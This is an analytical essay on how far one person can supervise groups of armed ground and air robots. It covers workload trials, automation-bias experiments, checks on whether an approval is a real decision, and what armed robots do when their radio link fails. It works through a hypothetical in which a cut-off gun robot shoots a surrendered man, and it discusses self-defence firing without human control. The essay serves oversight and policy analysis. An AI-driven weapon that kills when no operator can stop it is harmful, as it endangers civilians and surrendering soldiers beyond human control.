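The strongest evidence that one person can direct a very large group comes from OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a DARPA programme that tested swarms of small air and ground robots in mock towns. In the final trial, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, teams led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman had to find and secure important targets.

Raytheon's team measured its operators' workload. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report the results in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* and conclude that one person can. The operator, whom the team called the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town with the robots in it. The commander picked a tactic from a menu, such as surveying a building, and software could choose suitable vehicles and send them. In a statement from Oregon State University, Adams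 compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

Two people who had helped to develop the system took turns as commander. The researchers measured 12 shifts, four of which used only virtual vehicles because of rain. In the main outdoor shifts, the swarm had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, plus at least 30 virtual ones. Most were aircraft. On one day, for example, the commander had 71 aircraft and ten ground robots.

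Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm turned the readings into a workload score, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Of the 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1 per cent) were in the overload range. That share rose to 16.2 per cent during a 35-minute period when the team launched as many vehicles as possible in front of visitors.

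The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and had little to do with the size of the swarm. Network failures had kept almost all the real vehicles on the ground that day, and the commander was struggling to get orders through to 30 virtual ones. This suggests that the limit should be the number of robots a supervisor can handle in the worst ten minutes of a mission, when equipment is failing, rather than when everything works.

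One commander's account is closer to the problem of approving force. The commander reported feeling "red lined" when the software mixed real drones with virtual ones and couldn't be trusted to pick vehicles. The commander had to select only virtual drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew near the real ones. Assigning tactics to a large swarm was manageable, but the commander could not keep up for long with checking individual choices that could injure someone.

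Nobody in the trial appears to have approved force against individual targets. Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs. When a vehicle's camera read a tag, software looked up what it represented and triggered the response, a Bluetooth signal instead of a shot. The commander never had to judge from a blurred image whether someone was a fighter. The headset also had no eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from a model for the visual part of the workload, which is probably the most important part for an operator who approves targets by looking at pictures.

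Northrop Grumman's team had an even higher ratio, with one operator controlling 174 vehicles (84 aircraft and 90 ground robots), according to Taranta and colleagues. The operator could start a mission by drawing areas and routes on a map, and could choose from nine tactics for the whole swarm. But the ground robots couldn't navigate accurately enough to enter buildings reliably, so the team mostly did reconnaissance. The team left a full user study for later. Mapping a town requires few decisions about force, and the trial doesn't show how many such decisions the operator could have handled.

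The phrase "one operator" also leaves out the rest of the team. The operator worked with a commander who made the plan, an engineer who monitored the robots' condition and an officer in charge of field operations. Another eight or nine people handled the vehicles and safety, and a network specialist helped with the radios. That makes 13 or 14 people for 174 vehicles, or roughly 13 vehicles per person. The team expects to need fewer field staff as the technology matures, which seems reasonable for changing batteries. The split between commander, operator and engineer may last longer, because the team based it on how much one person could do without being overloaded.

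### Experiments since OFFSET

Newer experiments test attention more than command. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from one to seven. Accuracy hardly changed when the number of drones changed by only two from one clip to the next, but when the number rose by eight or more, accuracy fell and several participants described feeling stressed or panicked. After small reductions in the number of drones, workload ratings tended to stay high for a while.

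The participants weren't soldiers, and they neither commanded the drones nor approved force. Real software could report a missing drone automatically. The result is still useful for robot groups because their numbers change during a mission. An operator who takes over eight robots from a wounded colleague may do worse at first than someone who has supervised the same number from the start. A limit on group size should therefore come with a rule for handovers, such as a pause in requests to fire.

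*From One to Many* (2024), which studied robots that were not weapons, found that people considered a task harder when more robots were active, particularly when the task lasted longer. They also became more emotionally aroused. Deactivating some of the robots could reduce both effects, so a commander could park part of the group when the operator is struggling.

The Army's two-week simulation seems more encouraging because soldiers rated their workload as stable, but such ratings can understate the workload. On the day of the visitors at Fort Campbell, the commander's rating was below the algorithm's estimate in eight of 13 comparisons. At one point the commander reported 39 out of 100 while the algorithm estimated about 61, in the overload range. The algorithm can also be wrong, because stress can raise the heart rate of someone who isn't especially busy, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge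 that it probably overestimated the physical part of the workload. Even so, an operator's statement that the workload was fine is weak evidence that it was.

None of these experiments tested whether one person can properly approve lethal force for eight, 20 or 100 ground robots. A ratio from OFFSET shows how many vehicles a trained person could keep moving. Adams described the work as only a first step, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research*.

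### The military case for high ratios

Armies have good reasons to want more robots per soldier. If each robot needs its own driver, a large assault needs many drivers, and the enemy may be able to find and shell the places they work from. Young and Kott point out that in defence, robots guarding a cleared building would free the squad that a platoon normally leaves behind. Taranta and colleagues expect the span of control to rise from one robot per soldier to more than 150, making missions far more effective.

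Speed also matters. A soldier under fire doesn't want to wait in a queue for help, and an army that requires one careful supervisor per robot may lose to an army that doesn't.

These arguments are strong for moving, searching and carrying, where the trials support having one person supervise many robots. They are much weaker for approving force, because each target takes just as long to check carefully however many robots the army has. An army can meet much of the military need by setting separate limits for the two kinds of task. One person might direct 50 robots as they search a district while another approves targets for the three or four that carry guns. The limit for approving force should depend on how many requests can arrive at once and how long each takes to check properly, rather than on the number of robots in the group.

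Several aids can raise that second limit. In the queue example, software that filters out a third of the requests from nine robots could cut the average wait from four and a half minutes to 45 seconds. But a filter will probably remove the easy cases. If those took only ten seconds each, the rest take 40 seconds on average and the wait falls only to two minutes and 40 seconds. The filter also determines which reports the supervisor sees. Merging three robots' reports of the same man is fairly harmless, but a filter that hides reports of people surrendering because they don't look like threats is dangerous.

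Displays that summarise the group, such as heat maps, can also reduce workload. Hunt and colleagues note that operators often still need to see individual robots, for example to find out why one has failed. An operator approving an attack needs the particular robot's picture.

Adding a second operator cuts the average wait by far more than half. If two people share the queue from nine robots and each takes the next request, the average wait drops from four and a half minutes to about eight seconds. If one person takes four robots and the other takes five, it drops to 20 to 30 seconds. Sharing the queue is faster because neither operator sits idle while the other has a backlog, but both must know the whole area. These figures don't include the time the operators spend talking to each other.

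There is little experimental evidence on teams of operators, but it is favourable. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) reported an experiment with 28 participants and eight real robots, and concluded that some overlap between operators' responsibilities may work better than strict specialisation. At Fort Campbell, Raytheon's two commanders once directed the swarm together, each taking one side of the town. The researchers measured the workload of one of them, and it never reached overload. Operators did not have to approve the use of force in either case.

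Giving an operator very little to do is also unsafe. Verbruggen warns that people who only supervise machines become bored and inattentive, and that they need time to understand the situation when they suddenly have to take over. An operator who has seen nothing for three hours may need more than six seconds for the first alert.

### Signs of overload in the records

After a mission, a reviewer can look for signs of overload in the log of requests and decisions. The most direct sign is that requests waited longer for an answer when more were open. A more worrying sign is that the operator spent less time on each decision as the queue grew. If the operator took 30 seconds over a single request but four seconds over each when five were waiting, the later approvals may have been given without much thought. The log should include the pictures the operator saw, because there could be an innocent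 explanation, such as five pictures of the same tank.

Requests that expired without an answer are another sign, as are countdowns that ran out before the operator opened the alert. In the second case, the operator was effectively out of the loop for that shot, whatever mode the army had chosen.

Bursts of orders can also indicate trouble. The commander at Fort Campbell issued 14 tactics in about a minute during one of the overloaded periods. But a burst may be a plan the team prepared beforehand, so a judge should compare it with the mission plan. The log for the same period may also show blocked robots, system restarts or a sudden change in the number of robots, which all add work the planned ratio doesn't include.

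An operator who stops answering routine calls may be too busy to speak. At Fort Campbell, the researchers asked for workload ratings about every ten minutes, but the rating that would have coincided with a peak during the network failures is missing because of a distraction.

The log also has to record who gave each order. Raytheon's log didn't do this when its two commanders worked together, so the researchers couldn't tell how they had divided the work. With an armed group, the same omission would make it impossible to establish whether one of two operators had approved nearly everything.

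Finally, a judge can compare the number of approvals with the time available. Suppose a proper look took 30 seconds on average in realistic trials before the mission, and one operator approved 150 attacks in an hour. Proper looks at all 150 would have taken 75 minutes, so the operator must have approved at least some of them without one.

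## Whether the operator's approval is a real decision

An operator with only one robot to supervise and a minute to spare can still approve an attack without making a real decision. Suppose the scout in the freight yard marks a man beside the crane as an "armed person", and the operator waits a few seconds and presses the button because the software is usually right. The log shows a human approval and no sign of overload, but the operator made no independent judgement and would have approved the attack even if the software had mistaken a broom for a weapon.

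An approval is a real decision only if the operator was able to refuse, and would have refused if the picture had been different.

### What the approver needs

The operator can notice a broom only if the picture is clear enough to show it. The picture also has to include the surroundings, which a tight crop like the ones at Fort Knox can leave out.

The operator also needs to know how old the picture is and which robot took it. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 40 metres in 30 seconds, so if the picture is half a minute old, somebody else may now be standing at the position it shows. The source matters because Gun A may be reporting what its own camera detects or only relaying what the scout sent. The operator can't tell which by studying the screen more closely, because software has already filtered, combined and scored the data shown there, as *Crisis Governance at the Joints*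 points out.

The operator's screen can easily hide the software's uncertainty. The label "armed person" looks the same whether the software rated it almost certain or only slightly more likely than another label. A better screen would also show the second most likely label, such as "person with tool", and mark the parts of the person that the camera couldn't see.

This information helps only if the operator has enough time to use it. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the hypothetical example of a fighter pilot whose drones rapidly supply a list of targets. The software has wrongly tagged one of them, a civilian aircraft, as a threat, and the pilot may miss the error in the rush.

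An operator's freedom to refuse depends more on how the unit treats refusals than on the screen's design. If an officer questions every refusal and never questions an approval, a tired operator soon learns that approving causes less trouble. *Beyond Automation*, which is about doctors who supervise medical AI, lists authority and independence among the things a supervisor needs, along with knowledge, time and information. A corporal who must call a colonel before refusing has little authority or independence. The screen must also offer a way to refuse. In a drone experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all of them. An operator whose screen offers only a choice between two targets can't reject both.

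### When several robots repeat one error

A second robot's report can make an operator much more confident, sometimes with good reason. Suppose a group of robots passes 1,000 people in a town, 100 of whom are fighters. The software flags 90 per cent of the fighters, but also 10 per cent of everyone else. One robot therefore flags 90 fighters and 90 other people, so a flagged person is only 50 per cent likely to be a fighter.

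When a second robot looks at the same people, its report adds strong evidence if its errors are independent of the first robot's, meaning that it is no more likely to be wrong about someone when the first robot is wrong.

| Who has flagged the person | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Chance that the person is a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Two robots with independent errors | 81 | 9 | 90% |
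| Two robots, where the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 81 | 45 | 64% |
| Two robots with the same errors | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The operator may see the same two markers on the map in each of the last three cases.

Robots in a group can make the same errors for several reasons. They usually run the same software, so if one mistakes a shovel for a rifle, the others probably will too. They may be looking from the same side in the same bad light. An enemy can also try to cause a shared error. In the worst case, the second robot receives the first one's label and puts its own marker on the shared map without observing the object itself. A rule that requires all the robots to agree then gives no more protection than a single robot.

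Robots are less likely to make the same error if they use different kinds of sensors or view the person from different sides, though smoke can obscure both views. Each robot should also classify the person before it receives the other robots' labels, and the operator should be able to see whether it did.

These probabilities also depend on how many people in the area are fighters. If only one person in 100 is a fighter, someone flagged by one robot has about an 8 per cent chance of being a fighter. Independent reports from two robots raise that to 45 per cent, so the same robots would still be wrong about most of the people they both flag. A display that shows "90%" because the software detects 90 per cent of fighters would badly mislead an operator in this town.

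Adding human approvers may not help either, if they all see the same label. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) had people look for targets from a virtual drone in poor light, with an AI cue beside each object, then combined their individual answers into simulated teams. A majority vote of eight people was right 99 per cent of the time when the cue was correct, but only 42.6 per cent of the time when it was wrong, which is worse than a coin toss. The participants never talked to one another, and real teams might catch more errors by arguing. The experiment also tested people who shared a cue rather than robots that shared sensor data, but a vote fails in both cases because the voters all rely on the same wrong information.

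### Evidence that people follow wrong advice

The best-known military cases are from the 2003 Iraq war, when American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification. It also cites human mistakes and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. If that was the practice, the army had encouraged its crews to defer to the machine, and better individual judgement might not have been enough to prevent the accidents.

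Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries to measure how common automation bias is, which two accidents can't show. The participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the wings and tail, practised five times, and then identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

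People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A moderate background seems to make people more willing to defer. However, these figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers to AI than of how often AI misleads them.

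People deferred much more in a task closer to a decision to kill. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments with 135 and 423 people. Participants watched eight images flash by, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. They knew the robot could be wrong, and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children.

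When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. In the first experiment, their accuracy fell from 72 per cent before the advice to 54 per cent when the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65 to 41 per cent. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't model real military targeting.

Future officers did better at rejecting wrong AI advice in the aircraft task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. For the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the study's statistical model predicts that cadets would follow the AI 8.3 per cent of the time when it was wrong,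 against 18.2 per cent for the public. The model adjusts for the cadets' greater skill at the task itself, as they got 77 per cent of practice rounds correct against the public's 52 per cent.

The gap between 8 per cent and 67 per cent probably depends largely on whether people could check the advice. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants had the features they needed. In the missile task, the symbol had disappeared by the time the robot disagreed, so they could compare its answer only with an uncertain memory. The experiments differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that an operator with a live picture is much safer than one with only a label and a still image.

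The timing of the AI's advice may also matter. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, tested 17 people on a virtual drone task in which a marker turned red for a target and blue for a non-target. One version of the AI was faster but less accurate than the other. When the cue was wrong, participants were right 50.2 per cent of the time with the fast AI and 61.1 per cent with the slow one. Simulated teams of eight, which gave more weight to some members' answers than others, reached 74 per cent with the fast AI and 100 per cent with the slow one. The researchers argue that the delay let people form their own view first, so their errors were less alike. That is plausible, but speed and accuracy changed together, so the experiment can't show that the delay alone made the difference.

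Making the software more accurate doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct labels has little reason to examine the next one closely.

### The case for machine aid

Defenders of these systems point out that people also misidentify targets without any machine. With no advice and no time pressure, the cadets got almost a quarter of the practice aircraft wrong. People also reject good advice. In the easier rounds where the AI contradicted them, cadets wrongly followed it in 3.9 per cent of cases and wrongly rejected it in 44.4 per cent. Some may have been confident in their first answer, which Kahn and colleagues couldn't distinguish from distrust of the AI.

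Operators can kill civilians by overriding software that is correct. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode that identification under extreme stress. An army that trained its operators only to distrust software could cause more such deaths.

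An aid improves overall accuracy only if it is right often enough. With the fast AI in the 2026 drone experiment, people were right 87.1 per cent of the time when the cue was correct and 50.2 per cent when it was wrong. If the same people would have been right 80 per cent of the time without a cue (an invented figure), the cue would have to be correct more than about 81 per cent of the time to improve their accuracy. Even then, they could miss fewer soldiers but kill more civilians.

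The second part of the reply is that training and good displays reduce the bias. The West Point result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that training made the difference, because cadets differ from other young people in many ways and took the test three years after the public did. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) also warn that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. The case studies in their paper, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, include Army and Navy air defence incidents.

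Holbrook and colleagues suggest designing displays that make people think before they receive the AI's advice, or that give the advice only on request. Such methods reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. *Who is controlling whom?* goes further and proposes that the person decide and the AI check the decision. The operator would then have to look at the man before seeing any label. But participants in the missile and aircraft experiments also answered first, and many still switched to the machine's answer when it differed from theirs. Simplistic or demanding explanations may also increase misplaced trust.

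The experiments have shown that wrong advice makes people less accurate, and that at least one group of future officers resists it better than the public does. It is not yet known whether training caused this resistance, whether it would last through a night of combat, or whether a better screen would prevent wrongful attacks by ground robots.

### Telling a decision from a reflex

Since the evidence from other people and tasks is limited, an army should test its own operators on its own robots. One way is to plant false targets in an exercise with unloaded guns. Instructors could make the software label a man with a broom as an "armed person" and see whether the operator refuses to approve the attack.

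A perfect score can mislead if there are few planted targets. An operator who misses one false target in seven still has about a 5 per cent chance of catching 20 out of 20. Operators in an exercise also expect tricks, whereas in real operations targets may be so rare that attention fades. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes undersea searches in which tired operators may go through a whole set of sonar data without finding a threat. The planted targets should therefore be rare, and some should come at the end of a long shift. They should also include difficult errors that several robots share, because an operator who rejects a broom as a target may still approve a surrendering soldier whom three robots have labelled a threat.

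Refusal rates are easier to collect, but a reviewer can't interpret them without knowing how often the software is wrong in that place. If half of its proposals are wrong, as with one report in the town, an operator who refuses only 5 per cent of them must be approving many wrongful attacks. But if only 2 per cent are wrong, a careful operator might refuse just 2 per cent. Even a refusal rate that matches the error rate may hide bad choices. If ten proposals in 100 are wrong and the operator refuses ten, they could be the ten wrong ones, or ten chosen at random, of which we should expect only one to be wrong. Operators could therefore meet a commander's target for refusals without making better decisions.

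Decision times can reveal hurried approvals as well as overload, but a fast approval can still be a real decision. An experienced operator may recognise a tank in a second, or may have been watching it for ten minutes before the request arrived. A slow approval may come from an operator who was answering the radio. Hesitation doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since participants with the slow AI hesitated over wrong cues and still got almost four in ten wrong.

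Operators should also be able to say why they approved, because an operator who approved out of trust in the AI was acting by reflex. In an experiment described in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, nobody who worked without AI advice picked person C as the terrorist, but 35 per cent did so after learning that an AI had. When asked why, they said they trusted AI.

Even when an operator gives good reasons for an approval, they may be a justification found afterwards. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked with a robot or human adviser for three months and then chose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After advice to minimise total deaths, 48 per cent changed their choice. Of those, 93 per cent changed it again after the opposite advice. The cadets explained their choices by outcomes,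 duties, personal values and trust in the adviser. The human adviser had about as much influence as the robot, so the problem isn't limited to machines. The study posed a moral dilemma and didn't test target identification, but it suggests that sensible reasons are weak evidence of an independent decision. Whoever questions the operator should ask about specific details, such as what the targeted person was holding and who was standing nearby, before the operator learns whether the approval was correct.

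The most informative check records the operator's judgement before and after seeing the machine's advice. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends this for doctors, and *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a similar method for drone operators. In an exercise, the operator would first label the man from the picture alone, then see the software's label, and then decide. Because the instructors know who the man is, they can count how often the operator dropped a correct answer or corrected a mistake after seeing the software's label.

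This check can make operators look better than they are, because having to give their own answer first makes them examine the picture. If the army removes that step in combat to save a few seconds, the exercise results no longer apply.

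## What the robots do when the link to the operator fails

An operator who judges every picture independently still controls nothing if the orders don't reach the guns. Once a robot group loses contact, it follows only instructions that people set beforehand. Some come from the commander's orders that morning, and others from software that engineers wrote months earlier. An army may truthfully say that a group has a human in the loop while the radio works, but that description is incomplete unless it also covers what the guns do when the radio fails.

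### How links fail on the ground

Hills, buildings and other obstacles can block the signal to a ground vehicle, which is less of a problem for high-flying drones (The National Interest, *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria*). An enemy can also jam the link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, and a blast can break an antenna or destroy the operator's equipment. Kirichenko (2026) writes in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* that land robots are harder to jam than aerial drones. He doesn't explain why, but a hill that blocks the operator's signal may also block the jammer's.

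A link can also fail in only one direction. If pictures still arrive but orders don't get through, the operator can watch an attack without being able to stop it. If only orders get through, the operator may be approving an attack on a scene that has changed since the last picture arrived.

The robot needs to detect that the link has failed. Often, the operator's equipment sends a short signal at regular intervals, and the robot treats the link as lost if it receives no signal for a set period. If engineers make that period very short, the robot halts at every brief interruption, but if they make it long, the robot continues on outdated instructions.

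Armies have several ways to make links more reliable, each with its own weakness:

- A radio relay, on a robot or an aerial drone, passes signals around hills and walls. The group may then depend on one machine that the enemy can destroy.
- A satellite link works over long distances and behind hills. It needs a view of the sky, which a robot in a cellar doesn't have, and an enemy can jam it.
- A fibre-optic cable is immune to radio jamming. It can snag, break or run out, and because it normally connects one robot to one operator, the robots still need another way to exchange data with each other.

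### The Uran-9 in Syria

Some of the most detailed public figures on lost links come from the Uran-9, a Russian tracked robot with a 30-millimetre cannon that Russia tested in Syria. Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, presented the results at a conference in April 2018. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) reports that the Uran-9's designers intended it to work up to three kilometres from its operator, but among low-rise buildings it worked only up to 300 to 500 metres away. The operators lost control for up to a minute on 17 occasions and for up to an hour and a half on two others.

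The period of silence matters because, on these figures, a robot set to wait two minutes before treating the link as lost would have carried on through all 17 of the shorter interruptions.

It isn't clear what the Uran-9 did during the interruptions. Task & Purpose said at the time that it was unclear what "loss of control" meant. UNITED24 Media lists limited autonomous capabilities for when the signal fails and, separately, some ability to find and engage enemy forces without manual direction. If the two worked together, the robot could have fired while nobody controlled it, but none of these accounts reports that it did. They also don't give total hours of operation, so we can't calculate how often the link failed per hour. The figures are fairly credible, since Anisimov was criticising a weapon his own ministry was testing, though Bendett still qualifies them with "if true".

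### The evidence from Ukraine

Remote control seems to have worked much better in Ukraine. The robot that reportedly held a position for 45 days in late 2025 was remotely controlled, and Kirichenko quotes Mykola Zinkevych as saying "only the UGV system was present at the position." If the link had failed, nobody would have been there to defend the position or switch the gun off. Kirichenko doesn't mention any interruptions or say what the gun would have done during one.

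The reports on the 28-robot assault leave the same gap. The National Guard robot kept moving along a preset route without help from its operator, but this doesn't show what an armed robot would do with its gun. Armies have a good reason to keep this secret. If their robots stop when they lose the signal, an enemy who knew this would know that jamming could stop them.

### Five fallback choices

| When the link fails, the robot will | Military reason | Risk to civilians and soldiers | Control mode |
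|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and hold fire | It can't start a wrongful attack, and its crew know roughly where it is | Soldiers lose its support, and the enemy may capture its weapon | Firing: in the loop, because the gun still needs an approval |
| Withdraw | The army may save the robot and regain the link | It may hit people on the way, lead the enemy to its crew or expose the soldiers it was covering | Moving: out of the loop. Firing: in the loop |
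| Keep moving without firing | The mission survives short interruptions | It may drive into people, or stop among them with a loaded weapon | Moving: out of the loop. Firing: in the loop |
| Finish an approved attack | The enemy can't cancel the attack by jamming | The target may have surrendered, or a bystander may have arrived | Firing: in the loop at approval, out of the loop afterwards |
| Defend itself | The enemy can't simply walk up and take it | It may shoot a resident, a medic, a surrendering soldier or its own repair crew | Firing: out of the loop |

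An army can combine these choices, for example by having the robot stop for a minute and then withdraw if the link hasn't returned. The best choice also depends on the weapon. Stopping is usually safest for a robot with a machine gun, but a vehicle packed with explosives may stop beside an occupied house, where the residents won't know whether it can still explode.

The risk of finishing an approved attack depends mostly on what the operator approved. If the operator approved one burst at an identified man within the next few seconds, little is likely to change before the gun fires. If the operator approved an attack on every armed person in the area, the robots could attack people whom nobody has looked at. The law requires those responsible to call off an attack that proves unlawful, but nobody can do that over a failed link.

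Self-defence may be the most dangerous use of force for civilians, although it sounds the most modest. Soldiers may fire at someone who threatens their lives, but a robot that holds its fire risks only equipment, unless it is also protecting people. A person walking towards a stopped robot may be an enemy with a grenade or a resident who wants to move it away from their home. A captured robot could give the enemy a working machine gun, but an army could reduce that danger without shooting anyone by having the robot lock its gun and erase its data. Firing at an incoming drone is easier to justify, although the fragments can hit people.

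### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons used to have an explicit rule for lost communications. The 2012 version required designers to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), no longer contains that rule. It requires testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further input from the operator. A robot that has lost its link can't get that input, so it must end the attack when it reaches the limits of that time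 or area. Until then, this provision doesn't require it to hold fire.

Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the limit on area is new. He concludes that the Department of Defense can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The limits could still be very wide, however. He adds that the 2012 version required testing to "ensure" these results, so the new wording is softer.

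Dropping the old rule may have changed less than it seems. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review only if it is not designed to work as an autonomous weapon in any mode. A robot designed to choose its own targets after losing contact has such a mode, so it would normally need senior approval unless it is exempt or the department waives the review for urgent military need. The 2012 directive also allowed officials to approve autonomous weapons. Even so, the old rule gave designers a clear instruction about radio failure, and a reviewer now has to piece that instruction together from several provisions.

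One exemption covers supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, but only against objects. A robot might therefore be allowed to shoot down a drone without the senior review, but not to shoot at a person. Scharre explains that the 2012 exemptions kept people beside the weapon, where they could switch it off by hand if it malfunctioned. The operator of an uncrewed vehicle may be able to switch the weapon off only through the link.

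The exemption may not apply once that link fails. The directive defines supervised weapons as ones designed to let operators stop an attack even when the weapon fails, and it lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes of failure. Human Rights Watch (2023) treats the list as recognition that autonomous weapons have weaknesses. Read strictly, the definition excludes a robot that defends itself when nobody can stop it. An American lawyer could answer that the definition concerns the weapon's design and doesn't guarantee that the link will never fail.

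These provisions may soon change, because the update that President Trump ordered in June is overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline, which passed on 3 September. In a letter about the update, US senator Gallego (2026) asked what safeguards would accompany any change that shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

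No other country seems to have published a specific rule for armed robots that lose their link. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, compares the policies of Australia's coalition partners, but general wording such as the American phrase about "appropriate levels" of judgement leaves open what a robot should do when its link fails.

### When only some of the robots receive the order to stop

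With a single robot, the order to stop either arrives or doesn't. In a group, some robots may stop while others continue.

Suppose the four robots are back in the freight yard. The scout and Gun B are behind a row of containers and can reach the operator only through the relay. Gun A is near the gate, where it can also receive the operator's radio directly. The operator identifies a man with a rifle, checks both lines of fire and approves an attack by either gun. Ten seconds later, a shell destroys the relay. The man then drops his rifle and raises his hands. The operator sees this through Gun A's camera and, 18 seconds after the approval, orders every robot to cease fire.

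Gun A receives the order and holds its fire, but the scout and Gun B don't receive it. They can still exchange data with each other, so together they have a camera that can see the man and a gun that can hit him. The scout's software has no label for surrender. Gun B's software registers only that Gun A has stopped responding, and takes over the attack. If the approval has no time limit, Gun B shoots the surrendered man when it gets a clear line of fire, 60 seconds after the approval.

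If the approval expires after 20 seconds, Gun B holds its fire without needing to receive a message, because its own clock shows that the time has run out. But if Gun B had been in position earlier, it could still have fired in the two seconds between the operator's order and the expiry.

A cut-off gun can therefore start firing against the operator's wishes only until its approval expires. With a two-minute approval, Gun B would still have shot the man. If the commander had instead approved attacks on all armed persons in the yard until four o'clock and the relay had failed at ten past three, the scout and Gun B could have continued attacking for 50 minutes with nobody able to stop them.

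An expiry time works in a group only if every robot counts from the moment the operator gave the approval. If a robot starts counting when the message arrives, a 15-second delay means that a 20-second approval lasts 35 seconds. The clock also must not restart when one robot passes the attack to another, or the group could keep using an old approval indefinitely.

A stricter design lets the guns fire only while they keep receiving a fresh signal from the operator. If the signal stops, the guns stop firing, much as a train brakes when the driver lets go of a safety handle. However, an enemy can then disable every gun by jamming the signal.

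A robot that receives a stop order should pass it on to the others. Suppose the operator stops Gun A, which can still reach Gun B but reports only that it is unavailable. The software may then give the attack to Gun B. This error comes from a feature that armies want, the ability to reassign tasks when robots are lost. *China's War Wolves* (Singleton, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) describes a networked pack that can "continue operating even when individual systems fail", and Chinese military writings in which machines reassign units in real time. Software that compensates for destroyed robots needs to distinguish them from robots that a person has stopped.

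The larger the group, the more likely it is that an order will reach only some of the robots. If each robot has a 95 per cent chance of receiving an order, independently of the others, the chance that all receive it is about 86 per cent for three robots but only 36 per cent for 20. Sending the order three times would raise the chance for 20 robots to more than 99 per cent if each attempt were also independent. But after the relay is destroyed, the scout and Gun B will miss every repetition, because every message depends on the same broken link.

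The operator's screen should show which robots have confirmed a cease-fire order, not merely that the operator sent it. Soldiers who leave cover after seeing "cease fire sent" could walk in front of a robot that never received the order. A robot that hasn't confirmed may have stopped attacking and been unable to report this, but people nearby have to assume it is still attacking.

### Whether jamming makes autonomous firing unavoidable

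If armed robots stop whenever they lose contact with their operator, an enemy can easily disable them by cutting the link. An article in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical as the US military prepares for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Singleton and colleagues expect Chinese forces to face the same problem in an invasion of Taiwan. They quote a Chinese formula for delegating more work to machines, "human-set intent, machine-executed operations." Once the link fails, people control the robots only through the intent they set beforehand.

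The case is strongest for a robot that guards a position, because a defending force can't choose when the enemy arrives, while an attacking force can often wait or withdraw. If the Ukrainian gun had stopped working whenever it lost its link, Russian forces could have jammed the link and walked into the trench.

Opponents of autonomous firing can reply that an army doesn't have to automate both movement and firing just because jamming interrupts both. With its gun locked, a robot could drive back to where it last had a signal, follow a stored route or move its relay to a better place. It could also finish a brief attack on a target the operator had already identified. The American rule of 2012 made nearly the same distinction.

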